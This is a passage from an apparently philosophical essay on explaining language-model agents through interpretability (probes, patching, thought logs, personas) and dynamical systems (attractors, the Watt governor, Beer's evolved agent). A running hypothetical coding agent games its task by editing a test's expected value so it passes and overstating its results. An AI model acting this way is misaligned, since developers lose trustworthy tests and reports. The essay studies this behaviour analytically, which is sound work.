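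Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to get their answer sooner, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but have far less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. They think there is already strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they are less sure that these models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents impress them because they divide an objective into parts, write out a plan and follow it. However, the user supplies the objective, and nothing carries over from one session to the next.

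### A log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a research programme for finding states such as goals and plans. The programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, to a proposition, such as "the test passes".

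Finding a goal or plan inside the model takes more than a list of active concepts. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Likewise, the coding agent's features for "test" and "edit" could both be active whether it plans to edit the test or has decided not to. Identifying the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war starting could believe that one has started or be trying to start one.

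Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which one system reads another's internal state and lists its most important attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A similar log for the coding agent might show that the agent gave up on correct rounding at step twenty, or that it had come to believe the expected total was wrong.

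To write such a log, we need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two ideas, information and use, in most existing theories. A state carries information about cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, and it is used to represent cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at them. Probes provide evidence of information, while interventions such as steering and patching provide evidence of use. Philosophers increasingly think that a complete theory needs both.

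Goals are harder to identify inside a model than beliefs. To train a probe, a researcher needs examples with known answers. In a board game, the researcher knows where the pieces are and can check whether the model's activations carry that information. But nobody has an independent record of what the model wants, so Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily to goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. The model's written reasoning does contain whole propositions, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of what led to the answer.

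Chalmers grants that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm and environment, without mentioning attitudes. He replies that people might not understand such an account, that it would not explain why the system acted, and that it could miss generalisations. But he calls himself an explanatory pluralist and expects the algorithmic account to predict better in many cases. His position is weaker than the higher-level thesis, which holds that some facts about trajectories can only be explained at a higher level. He also defines goals broadly enough to count a thermostat as aiming at 70 degrees. List thought that goals add nothing to our understanding of a thermostat, so finding that an agent has a goal in this sense would not show that the goal explains much.

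### An agent in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an agent's beliefs and plans inside the model, then compared them with the agent's moves.

The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It moved around square grids measuring 7 to 15 squares on a side. The researchers wrote the grids out as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and a target. At each step the model received the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose to go up, down, left or right. Some grids had no interior walls and others were mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

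The agent chose a move on a shortest route 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the target, made no significant difference, so the agent was probably not relying on a habit such as moving towards the bottom right.

A key the agent didn't need affected it more. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still reached the target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set, two equally short routes led to the target and one had a key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would presumably do so in about half.

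Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys open doors even when the grid had no door. The description "it wants to reach the target by the shortest route" fits most but not all of the agent's behaviour. A behavioural measure would record the detours as errors, but it would not show whether the agent wanted the key, thought it needed the key or had misread the grid.

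### Reading the agent's map

To tell these apart, the researchers tried to read the agent's picture of the grid from its activations. They recorded activations for three tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and for three more after it finished. They then trained probes to predict from one token's activations and a square's coordinates whether the square was open or held a wall, the agent or the target.

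A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, identified about 70% of squares correctly. It did best on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Such a grid has 121 squares and only one target, so a probe could score well overall while getting the target wrong. The nonlinear probe labelled the target square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best single guess at the target's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at locating walls than at locating the target.

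The gap between the two probes may mean that the model stores the map in a complicated way, or that the researchers probed for the wrong variables. In earlier work on the board game Othello, results changed greatly when researchers probed for which squares belonged to the player about to move, instead of which were black. If a model represents the target as "two up and three to the left", probing for coordinates might make its map look disorganised.

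The researchers next used the decoded maps to reinterpret the agent's mistakes. At each step, they worked out the best moves on the decoded map as well as on the real grid. A move that was wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map could be a sensible move by an agent with a mistaken belief. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the mistaken moves were of this kind. The results by wall density are more revealing:

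| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from a poor picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the mistakes must fit the agent's map by chance. In an open area, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so about half of all mistakes would be optimal on a map with the target in a random direction. In a maze, usually only one move is optimal, so a wrong map would account for fewer mistakes, and the last column also falls from open areas to mazes. A comparison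 with maps displaced at random by the same distance would show how much of the 57.9% is not due to chance.

Another problem with treating the decoded map as the agent's belief is that it usually predicts the agent's moves slightly worse than the real grid does, averaging 82.5% against 86.9% over the five grid sizes. If the agent acts on this map, the map should predict its moves better. The researchers attribute the gap to having forced a blurred position into a single square. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the target, the decoded map matched the agent's moves better than the real grid did, though allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal. They also found that most moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid (87% on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest). Many of the map's errors therefore seem to come from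 the probe rather than the agent.

### Reading the agent's plan

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict up to ten of the agent's moves from the same activations. It had to predict them all at once, so it couldn't use its prediction of one move to predict the next. They scored it by how often it got all of the first N moves right. Random guessing would score 0.25ᴺ.

The best decoder predicted the model's first move 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% of the time using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The later activations were also better for predicting sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier ones were better for longer sequences. The decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases using the earlier activations, about 75 times the rate for random guessing. The probe's accuracy on the map similarly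 fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action.

A powerful decoder might solve the maze itself instead of reading the model's plan. If so, a decoder with four layers should have consistently beaten one with two, but it did not. Random guessing is still an easy baseline to beat on long sequences, because routes often continue in a straight line and a decoder could learn that "right, right, right" is common. The result is good evidence that the activations contain the next move and weaker evidence that they contain a plan several moves long.

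### Changing what the probes read

The probes provide the kind of evidence that Chalmers calls information. To test whether the model uses that information, Arghal and colleagues applied activation patching. They made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the target, and kept the pairs where the best moves differed and the model chose correctly on both grids. They then copied activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations held the position that the model was acting on, its move should have changed.

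They patched one layer at a time, trying three layers and four places in the text: the whole grid, the squares that had changed, and the tokens the probes had read before and after the reasoning. None of these 456 attempts changed the model's move. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either for the grid or just before the action, and then patching always worked. In 144 control cases where both grids called for the same move, patching did not change it.

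The success of the full replacement is weak evidence of a map or plan. Replacing the grid's activations in every layer is close to showing the model the other grid, which ought to change its move. The failures are more informative, because some were at the tokens where the probes had decoded the map. The activations there contain the positions of the agent and target, but changing them at one of the tested layers did not change what the agent did.

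This doesn't prove that the model ignores the map. It may hold the same information in several layers, so that the unpatched copies outweigh the patched one. Similarly, when Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions given to their web agent, it could still find a page element in its history. The model may also have chosen a move in its written reasoning, where later forward passes can read it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers and that they have not yet established a causal link.

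Experiments on rhyming verse provide better causal evidence of planning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, 2026) reports that adding a vector at the end of one line can change the rhyme at the end of the next, along with the words leading up to it. This works in models with as few as one billion weights. The result suggests that the model uses an early state to prepare for a later word, although the plan covers only one line.

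A map that guided every move would represent where the target is, but not whether the agent is trying to reach it. An agent told to avoid the target would need the same map. To find the goal, researchers could give the model identical grids with different instructions, look for what differs in its activations, and check whether swapping that difference sends it towards the target or away from it. They would also need a task in which the model has to carry the goal from one step to the next. GPT-OSS-20B didn't have to, because every prompt showed it the whole grid and its instructions named the target. The researchers had tried hiding parts of the grid, but the agent kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from 2025.

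### What an intention would have to do

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether language models have anything like intentions, which are more specific than desires. In a long interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*, he describes five marks of an intention, drawing heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman:

- It has a directive function. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief if the fridge is empty, but someone who intends there to be beer in the fridge should go and buy some.
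- It can concern the distant future, like an intention to retire at seventy.
- It can be abstract. Someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having decided which one.
- It involves commitment. A person can want both cake and a diet, but intending to eat the cake settles the matter, and the person doesn't reopen it without a reason.
- It takes part in planning. An intention to go on holiday leads to an intention to buy tickets and rules out a meeting at home in the same week.

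Williams does not treat these marks as a strict definition and thinks that a model might have states with some but not others. The coding agent's supposed intention to get the test passing would need all five. It would have to direct the agent's actions, last for thirty steps, leave open how to make the test pass, survive failed repairs, and lead to smaller intentions, such as to open the right file.

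Williams examines two kinds of internal state that researchers have found in language models: function vectors and output features. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then "up", a model will usually continue with "down". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector, and that adding it to a run without examples makes the model perform the task. An output feature directly raises the probability of particular tokens. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end a line can become active before the model has written that line.

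Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise Williams's verdicts. Both kinds of state plausibly have a directive function and can be abstract. Both can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, though a single command from the coding agent is forty tokens long. Commitment and planning are more doubtful. A model that has apparently settled on "hat" as its rhyme may also keep "cat" active, and "cat" can influence the line too. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they aren't intentions in the human sense.

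A later finding also weakens the case for abstraction. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for the same concept in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly at right angles, although each drove the model's performance. Other vectors represented the concept more consistently across formats. The state that controls a behaviour may therefore differ from the state that represents the concept in general. If the same holds for agents, a "make the test pass" vector from one repository might do nothing in another with a different test runner.

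### Beliefs, acceptances and fallback plans

Friedman and Duede think such findings can't show which mental state a model has. Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscience should begin with behaviour, and Friedman and Duede extend that argument to language models. Their main example, also from Bratman, is the difference between believing something and accepting it. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and build a defence on that without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on the practical stakes.

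A probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't test whether the model believes a statement or only accepts it. A statement the model only accepts can also guide its answers, fit with its other statements and appear across many subjects. The probe might even track something other than truth, such as what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in the training examples. Friedman and Duede argue that to rule out these alternative explanations, researchers must vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

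They make a similar point against Williams's doubts about commitment. People often prepare a Plan B, and having one can affect how they carry out Plan A. A traveller who intends to take the train may leave early enough to catch the bus if the train doesn't come. The active "cat" feature might be such a fallback rather than a sign that the model hasn't committed to "hat". We can't tell which it is from the two features alone.

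Friedman and Duede propose treating a language model as a participant in a conversation and varying its situation in four ways: its training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. For the coding agent, one could change the developer's request, take away its access to the test file, or remove the record of its failed repairs. They think work on internal mechanisms can provide only part of the answer, and probably not the largest part.

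Behaviour alone can't show whether a coding agent that changes a test's expected total from 10.13 to 10.12 believes the old total was wrong or merely accepts this in order to finish. Suppose the developer adds that the invoices will go to the tax office, and the agent stops editing the test. We would expect this if the agent had merely accepted the new total, since the stakes are now higher. But an agent that believed the new total might also want to check it before the invoices were sent. Looking inside the model could help. If a reliable probe showed that the model represented "10.13 is correct" as true while it wrote 10.12, acceptance would be the better explanation.

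Researchers could test for a fallback plan in the same way, by suppressing the "cat" feature and, in half the cases, also preventing the model from using "hat". If "cat" is a fallback, suppressing it should do the most harm when the model can't use "hat". If the model hasn't committed to either word, suppressing "cat" should also change many lines in which "hat" is available.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a more general doubt in the tradition of W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence equally well, even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is ideally rational. A thought log would then reflect the interpreter's choices as well as facts about the system. The abstract concludes that we must either give up the interpretationist approach or find stricter constraints.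 Causal tests on internal states might supply some of these, since two interpretations that fit the same behaviour can predict different results when a researcher changes one state. But such tests help an interpretationist only if internal facts count as evidence about what the agent believes and wants.

### Personas and emotions

The states described so far have specific contents, such as a target's position or a word to rhyme with. A broader state might explain more of what an agent does over a long run. Suppose the coding agent edits a test in one repository, skips the documentation in another and overstates its results in a third. We could explain each action with a separate goal, or explain all three by saying that the agent acts like a careless contractor. Researchers call such a character a persona.

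*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave an early reason to take seriously the idea that goals and plans can be found inside a model. Language models train on text written by people with particular beliefs and goals. To predict how a text continues, a model can infer what kind of agent probably wrote it, and this inference influences what the model writes next. For example, if the context seems to be written by someone who cuts corners, the model may cut corners too.

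A persona explains an action less directly than a goal does, because it makes some goals and methods more likely without specifying an outcome. It should also link different kinds of behaviour. If carelessness explains the edited tests, agents that edit tests should skip documentation more often than other agents, and an intervention that reduces one behaviour should reduce the other. If the behaviours vary independently, "careless" describes them but doesn't explain them.

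One objection is that a model playing a character has no character of its own. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) compares this view with how we read fiction. We can predict what a character in a novel will do because a writer with real intentions created the character, but it is less clear what fills the writer's role in a language model. The paper accepts that early models may have combined patterns from human writing with nothing in that role, but considers this less plausible for assistants, which companies have trained to keep a stable personality. For explaining a trajectory, though, whether the character is real matters less than whether one lasting set of internal states produces the character's behavior.

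The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better supported in one respect than the grid-world map, because there is evidence that the model uses the "desperate" vector as well as evidence that the vector carries information. But this vector doesn't represent what the model is desperate for. It may help explain why an agent cheats. To explain why the agent cheats by editing the test, we would also need to know the task or a more specific goal.

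*Three frameworks for AI mentality* also warns against taking the vector's name literally. It calls concepts such as belief and desire "shallow" because they depend mostly on what a state does, while pain and emotion are "deep" because they depend on how the system is built. By this standard, a vector could make a model act desperate without the model having the emotion. The vector could still explain the cheating, because that explanation depends only on the vector's effects.

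Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the activations, so any desperation that steers an agent for thirty steps probably depends on the record of failures in the context. A scaffold that deleted that record might calm the agent without any change to the network.

Evidence from Anthropic about broader traits is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. We would expect these results if the training had changed the models' general character and not just one habit. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores without improving the results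 of separate audits.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods may still work better than others, but this is a reason to doubt that a single persona underlies everything a model does. If a trait appears in conversation but not when the model edits code, it can't explain those edits.

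Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They suggest two replies. Each session might create a separate agent with its own goals, so a persona would only have to last for one run. Explaining why forty of the coding agent's fifty runs ended in an edited test would then mean explaining why the same weights and request so often produced a similar persona. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce behaviour that looks inconsistent. If so, the coding agent should leave the tests alone whenever the developer makes clear that an edited test would be worse than a failing one, however the request is worded.

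## Closed loops and attractors

Most of the coding agent's runs could end in an edited test even if the model has no stable persona and keeps no goal from one step to the next. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, although nothing in the marble represents the bottom. An agent's actions change what it reads next, and this loop might similarly lead from many starting points to one outcome. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time, lets us define this behavior precisely.

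### States, attractors and basins

A system's state is everything about it that affects what it does next. An update rule F turns each state into the following one:

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

The rule can involve chance. For a system that changes continuously, it gives a rate of change instead of a next state. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, counts even Turing machines as dynamical systems, so digital computers qualify. For the coding agent, the state consists of the files and the history that the model reads, and F combines the model, the sampler, the scaffold and the test runner. Every agent loop has a state and an update rule, so calling it a dynamical system doesn't yet explain anything.

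A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x. A pencil standing on its tip is at a fixed point, but the slightest push knocks it over. An attractor is a state, or a set of states such as a repeating cycle, that the system returns to after small disturbances. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. Two systems are coupled if the state of each affects how the other changes.

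To check whether an edited test is an attractor, it is better to restore the original file, let the agent carry on, and see whether it edits the test again than to count how many runs end in an edit. An agent could edit the test in forty of fifty runs without the edited test being an attractor. If it had a steady 4% chance of editing the test at each step and a 1% chance of finding an honest repair, 80% of long runs would end in an edit just because edits were four times as likely.

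People can find two attractors in their own hands. If they wag both index fingers slowly, the fingers settle into one of two patterns: they point inwards together and then outwards together, or they move in parallel like windscreen wipers. At high speed, only the first pattern lasts. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses a model of this that Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985. Let φ be the difference in phase between the fingers, which is 0° for the first pattern and 180° for the second. Then

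dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are fixed points at every speed, because both sines are zero there. The first is always an attractor, but the second is one only while b/a is above 0.25. Until then, the boundary between the two basins lies where cos φ = −a/(4b). At b/a = 1 this is about 104°, so fingers that start 100° apart fall into the first pattern and fingers that start 110° apart fall into the second. At b/a = 0.3 the boundary has moved to 146°, and at 0.25 it reaches 180° and the second basin disappears. The model also predicts that people who switch patterns as they speed up won't switch back when they slow down, because by then they are in the other basin.

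### The Watt governor

In a 1995 essay, "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a coupled system, the Watt governor, to question whether thinking has to consist of computing steps. The governor regulates steam engines. An engine that drives several looms slows down when someone attaches another loom, unless it gets more steam. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, explains how the governor provides it. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

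*What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post about van Gelder's essay, contrasts this with a computational governor, which would measure the speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and repeat. Van Gelder argued that no such sequence describes Watt's device well. The engine's speed is changing the angle of the arms at the same time as the angle is changing the speed, so any division into steps would be arbitrary. With θ for the angle and ω for the speed, the equations are:

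d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

I dω/dt = P₁(θ) − P

The three terms in the first equation are the outward effect of the rotation, the pull of gravity and friction. In the second, the speed changes according to the difference between the turning force from the steam, P₁, and the load, P. The other letters are constants. We can't solve either equation alone, because the speed appears in the equation for the angle, and the angle determines the steam in the equation for the speed.

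Weinberger points out that the governor keeps the engine's speed stable but not constant, though writers often call it constant. Once the engine has settled, P₁ must equal P. A heavier load therefore needs more steam, which needs a more open valve, lower arms and a slightly slower engine, so each load has its own fixed point. The arms move only when the speed changes, so an engineer who held the speed fixed from outside would stop the governor from matching steam to load. Researchers who hold one variable in an agent's loop fixed to study its effects could likewise disable the regulation they are trying to understand.

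Weinberger also uses a bathtub, with a running tap and an open drain, to show how an effect can differ between the short and the long run. If someone widens the drain, water flows out faster at first. The level then falls, the pressure drops, and the outflow slows until it equals the inflow again. If 10 litres a minute come in, 10 litres a minute will eventually go out through any drain, as long as the tub neither overflows nor runs dry. Widening the drain therefore has no long-run effect on the outflow. Someone who explained only the initial increase would get this wrong, and would have to trace the loop from outflow to water level and back to outflow to correct it.

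Van Gelder also held that the governor contains no representation of the engine's speed. Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent it, as the psychologist Tonneau reports. This is reasonable by the two standards that Chalmers found in most theories of representation, since the angle carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. If Bechtel is right, a closed loop can contain representations.

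The argument from continuity doesn't carry over to language-model agents. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), van Gelder contrasted the view that cognitive agents are dynamical systems with the view that they are digital computers. The coding agent runs on a digital computer and acts in separate steps. The model finishes writing a command before the test runner starts. But the agent's actions and its surroundings still determine each other over time, and this can matter even when the steps are separate.

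### One controller, two outcomes

Suppose x measures how far some quantity is from where it should be, and a controller tries to bring it back to zero. At each step, the environment follows the rule

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t)

where u is the controller's action and b is how strongly the environment responds. Without any control, the error grows by 20% a step. The controller's rule is u(t) = −x(t), so it pushes against the error with equal size. Starting from 10, the error develops as follows:

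| Step | Error with b = 0.5 | Error with b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 16.1 |

The controller is identical in both columns, and its first action is −10 in both. A researcher who studied only the controller would find that it reverses the sign of its input, but could not tell whether the error would shrink or grow. To work that out, we have to put the controller's rule into the environment's:

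x(t+1) = (1.2 − b)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − b, which is 0.7 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Zero is a fixed point in both cases, but it is an attractor only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so b must be between 0.2 and 2.2. The error grows if the environment responds too weakly or too strongly. With b = 2.5, for example, the factor is −1.3, and the error swings from 10 to −13, then to 16.9. Stability therefore depends on the controller and the environment together.

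Different controllers can also produce the same errors. With b = 0.1, a controller five times as strong, u(t) = −5x(t), again gives a factor of 0.7 and reproduces the first column exactly. This is a simple case of multiple realisation. Saying that the error died away because the factor was between −1 and 1 covers both controllers and every suitable environment, while a description of one controller does not.

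None of this refutes the chaining thesis. We derived the factor from the controller's rule and the environment's rule alone, so a defender of chaining can say that the two rules together entail the result. The same is true of the bathtub and the governor.

The chain must contain the rules as well as the values they gave in one run. We can't tell from those values alone what would have happened if someone had added 5 to the error at step three. With b = 0.5, the effect of that addition would shrink to 3.5 at the next step, then to 2.45, and this tendency to recover makes zero an attractor. Once the chain includes the rules, both sides agree about how x will behave.

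They can still disagree about what explains it. The factor 1.2 − b describes neither the controller nor the environment. A defender of chaining can call the factor a consequence of an explanation we already had. A defender of the higher-level thesis can answer that a description of the atoms in Putnam's peg also entails that the peg won't go through the round hole, and that a description can entail a fact without explaining it well.

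The derivation was also unusually easy because the state was a single number and both rules were linear, so substitution took one line. For most systems, we could know every rule exactly and still have no quicker way to find the attractors than running the system from many starting points.

### An agent that catches circles

Beer's simulated agent is complicated enough for this to matter. It moves left and right along the ground while an object falls towards it. If the object is a circle, the agent should catch it, and if it is a diamond, the agent should get out of the way. Its eye consists of seven rays, each of which produces a stronger signal the closer the object is along that ray. Seven sensory neurons pass these signals to five interneurons, which are all connected to one another, and these drive two motor neurons. With slightly different letters, the equation for each neuron is

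τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + cⱼ) + Iᵢ

The neuron's activity s fades on its own, and signals from other neurons and the eye raise or lower it. The strength of each connection between neurons is w, and the input from the eye is I. The function σ keeps each neuron's output between 0 and 1, c sets how easily the neuron becomes active, and τ sets how slowly it responds.

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections. It varied them and kept the networks whose agents ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. The best network scored 97.08% on average over 10,000 random trials. Its agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then scans from side to side beneath it. The scans get smaller until the agent stops if the object is a circle, while a diamond makes the agent move far away. Beer tested other shapes and found that the agent relies mainly on width. The circles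 are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switches from catching to avoiding at about 33.

Beer looked for neurons that detect circles or corners and found none. Two experiments suggest why. When Beer held the object still 75 units above the agent, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, but at 50 units it did the opposite. When Beer swapped one shape for the other during the fall, the effect on the outcome changed several times with the timing of the swap, as if the agent repeatedly made and reversed its decision. Beer concludes that the distinction between circles and diamonds emerges only as the object falls and the agent moves, and is not present in the network alone.

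To explain how, Beer calculated what the agent would do if the object stopped at each possible position and the network had time to settle. The agent would move towards the object at some positions, move away at others, and stop in a region near the middle. In a real trial the object keeps falling, so the equilibrium moves while the network is still approaching it. The agent's neurons respond with a delay, so it overshoots the object and comes back, which produces the scanning. A circle eventually drifts into the stopping region when the agent has little sideways movement left, so the agent stays under it. A diamond is wider and crosses more rays, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so the agent leaves before it can settle.

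This account predicted that the agent would catch diamonds in two ranges of width, both larger than any it had been exposed to during evolution. The object crosses the middle of the agent's view on each scan, and the agent catches circles at the fourth crossing. The stopping region lies higher up for wider objects, so an object of the right width should meet it at an earlier crossing. Beer already knew that the agent caught some shapes slightly narrower than a full diamond, and the third crossing explained these. The second and first crossings should produce the two predicted ranges. Beer tested wider diamonds and found both, one from about 48 to 54 and the other starting at about 59.

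Beer also explained the network's behaviour in terms of individual neurons. During the final scan under a circle, one interneuron becomes active and inhibits the interneuron that was driving the movement. If this inhibition stops the agent, cutting the connection between the two interneurons at that moment should make the agent miss the circle. Beer cut it just as the circle entered the stopping region, and the agent moved past the circle and then avoided it.

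Each side therefore has a successful prediction. The lesion result came from studying the circuit, and someone who had only the map of stopping regions would not have known which connection to cut. The extra ranges of width came from studying the agent and its environment together. They depend on how fast the object falls and how the rays spread out, which are not facts about the network. A defender of chaining can add these facts, and the full system then has just sixteen equations. But Beer had written down all sixteen before the analysis began, and although they entailed the extra ranges, finding those ranges still required the map of the coupled system.

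The philosopher Andy Clark called Beer's paper a "tour de force" in his commentary, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. But the paper analyses only one small agent, and Beer had not yet checked whether other networks that evolved for the same task work in the same way. Beer holds that describing the coupled system as a whole tells us what its behaviour is like, but that to explain how the behaviour arises, we have to separate the agent from its environment and study how they interact.

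### Does an attractor explain anything?

Beer's account describes parts and what they do, but the equation for wagging fingers has no terms for nerves or muscles. Philosophers disagree about whether such an equation explains the movement or only describes it.

One tradition holds that we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the conditions beforehand. The finger model fits this well, since we can deduce the final pattern from the speed and the starting phase. Zednik says that in 2008 Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein used a version of the model for coordination between two people as an example of research that had given up mechanistic explanation for dynamical systems theory. The model's range supports their view, since researchers have adapted it to animal walking and to speech, which involve very different parts. It also predicts how the fingers will recover if something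 knocks them out of rhythm, so it does more than summarise past observations.

Craver has objected that a model like this lets us answer questions about what would happen in other conditions without showing why the relations hold or when they would break down. The finger equation works for systems that behave like two coupled oscillators, but we can't tell from it which systems those are. Kaplan and Craver (2011) therefore argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. In the full version, which Zednik quotes in "Mechanisms in Cognitive Science", the variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The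 governor's equations meet this requirement because θ is the angle of the governor's arms and P₁ is the force of the steam. The finger model seems to fail because φ describes the movement we wanted to explain.

The requirement may be too strict. Daniel Weiskopf's counterexample is a model of how people recognise objects in which some connections work at infinite speed. No part of a brain could do this, but the assumption helps researchers see what synchronised firing contributes. Zednik replies that making one factor easier to understand is different from explaining the behaviour, and he expects researchers to replace such assumptions when they need to match details like reaction times.

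In the 2011 paper, Zednik also rejects the assumption that a dynamical explanation must appeal to laws instead of mechanisms. Differential equations can describe either. Beer's first fourteen equations describe one part of a mechanism, the agent's brain with its senses and motors, and the last two describe the other, the changing positions of agent and object. The two parts are tightly coupled, but Beer's map isolates the agent's contribution by showing what the agent would do if the object stood still. That is a definite fact about the agent, even though the object never does stand still. This counts against the view of some philosophers that such coupling makes mechanistic explanation impossible, because each part's behaviour always depends on the other's and we can't say what either contributes.

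Zednik's second example comes from research on infants. If an adult hides a toy at place A several times and then at place B, babies under about a year old often still reach for A. In 2001 Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled the tendency to reach for each place as a quantity that changes over time, with an input that is the sum of three others:

S = S_task + S_specific + S_memory

Three terms in the model stand for the layout of the task, the adult's latest cue and the memory of earlier reaches. Jean Piaget had attributed the infant's mistake to an immature concept of an object, but the model produces it from ordinary looking, reaching and remembering. Zednik considers the model a sketch of a mechanism because each term stands for a process neuroscientists could look for in the brain.

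Modelling dynamics can also answer questions about a mechanism whose parts biologists already know. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* leads to a protein that suppresses the gene's own activity. This feedback could make the amount of protein rise and fall every day, but the swings could also die out. Albert Goldbeter's equations showed that they can continue indefinitely. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen use this case to argue that taking a mechanism apart and modelling its dynamics complement each other. Similarly, in the controller example, knowing that the controller pushes against the error wasn't enough to determine whether the error would shrink.

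Some philosophers still argue that mechanisms are unnecessary. Meyer (2018), in *The Nonmechanistic Option*, defends the finger model as an explanation by appealing to Woodward's account of causation, which requires only that intervening on one variable would change another. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes a neuroscience explanation that doesn't fit the mechanists' framework and classes it as a "minimal model". Minimal models explain why systems with different parts behave alike by showing that the differences don't matter. Someone defending the higher-level thesis needs a similar explanation for forty runs that reach the same end through different circuits. A minimal model would not help explain why one particular run took the path it did.

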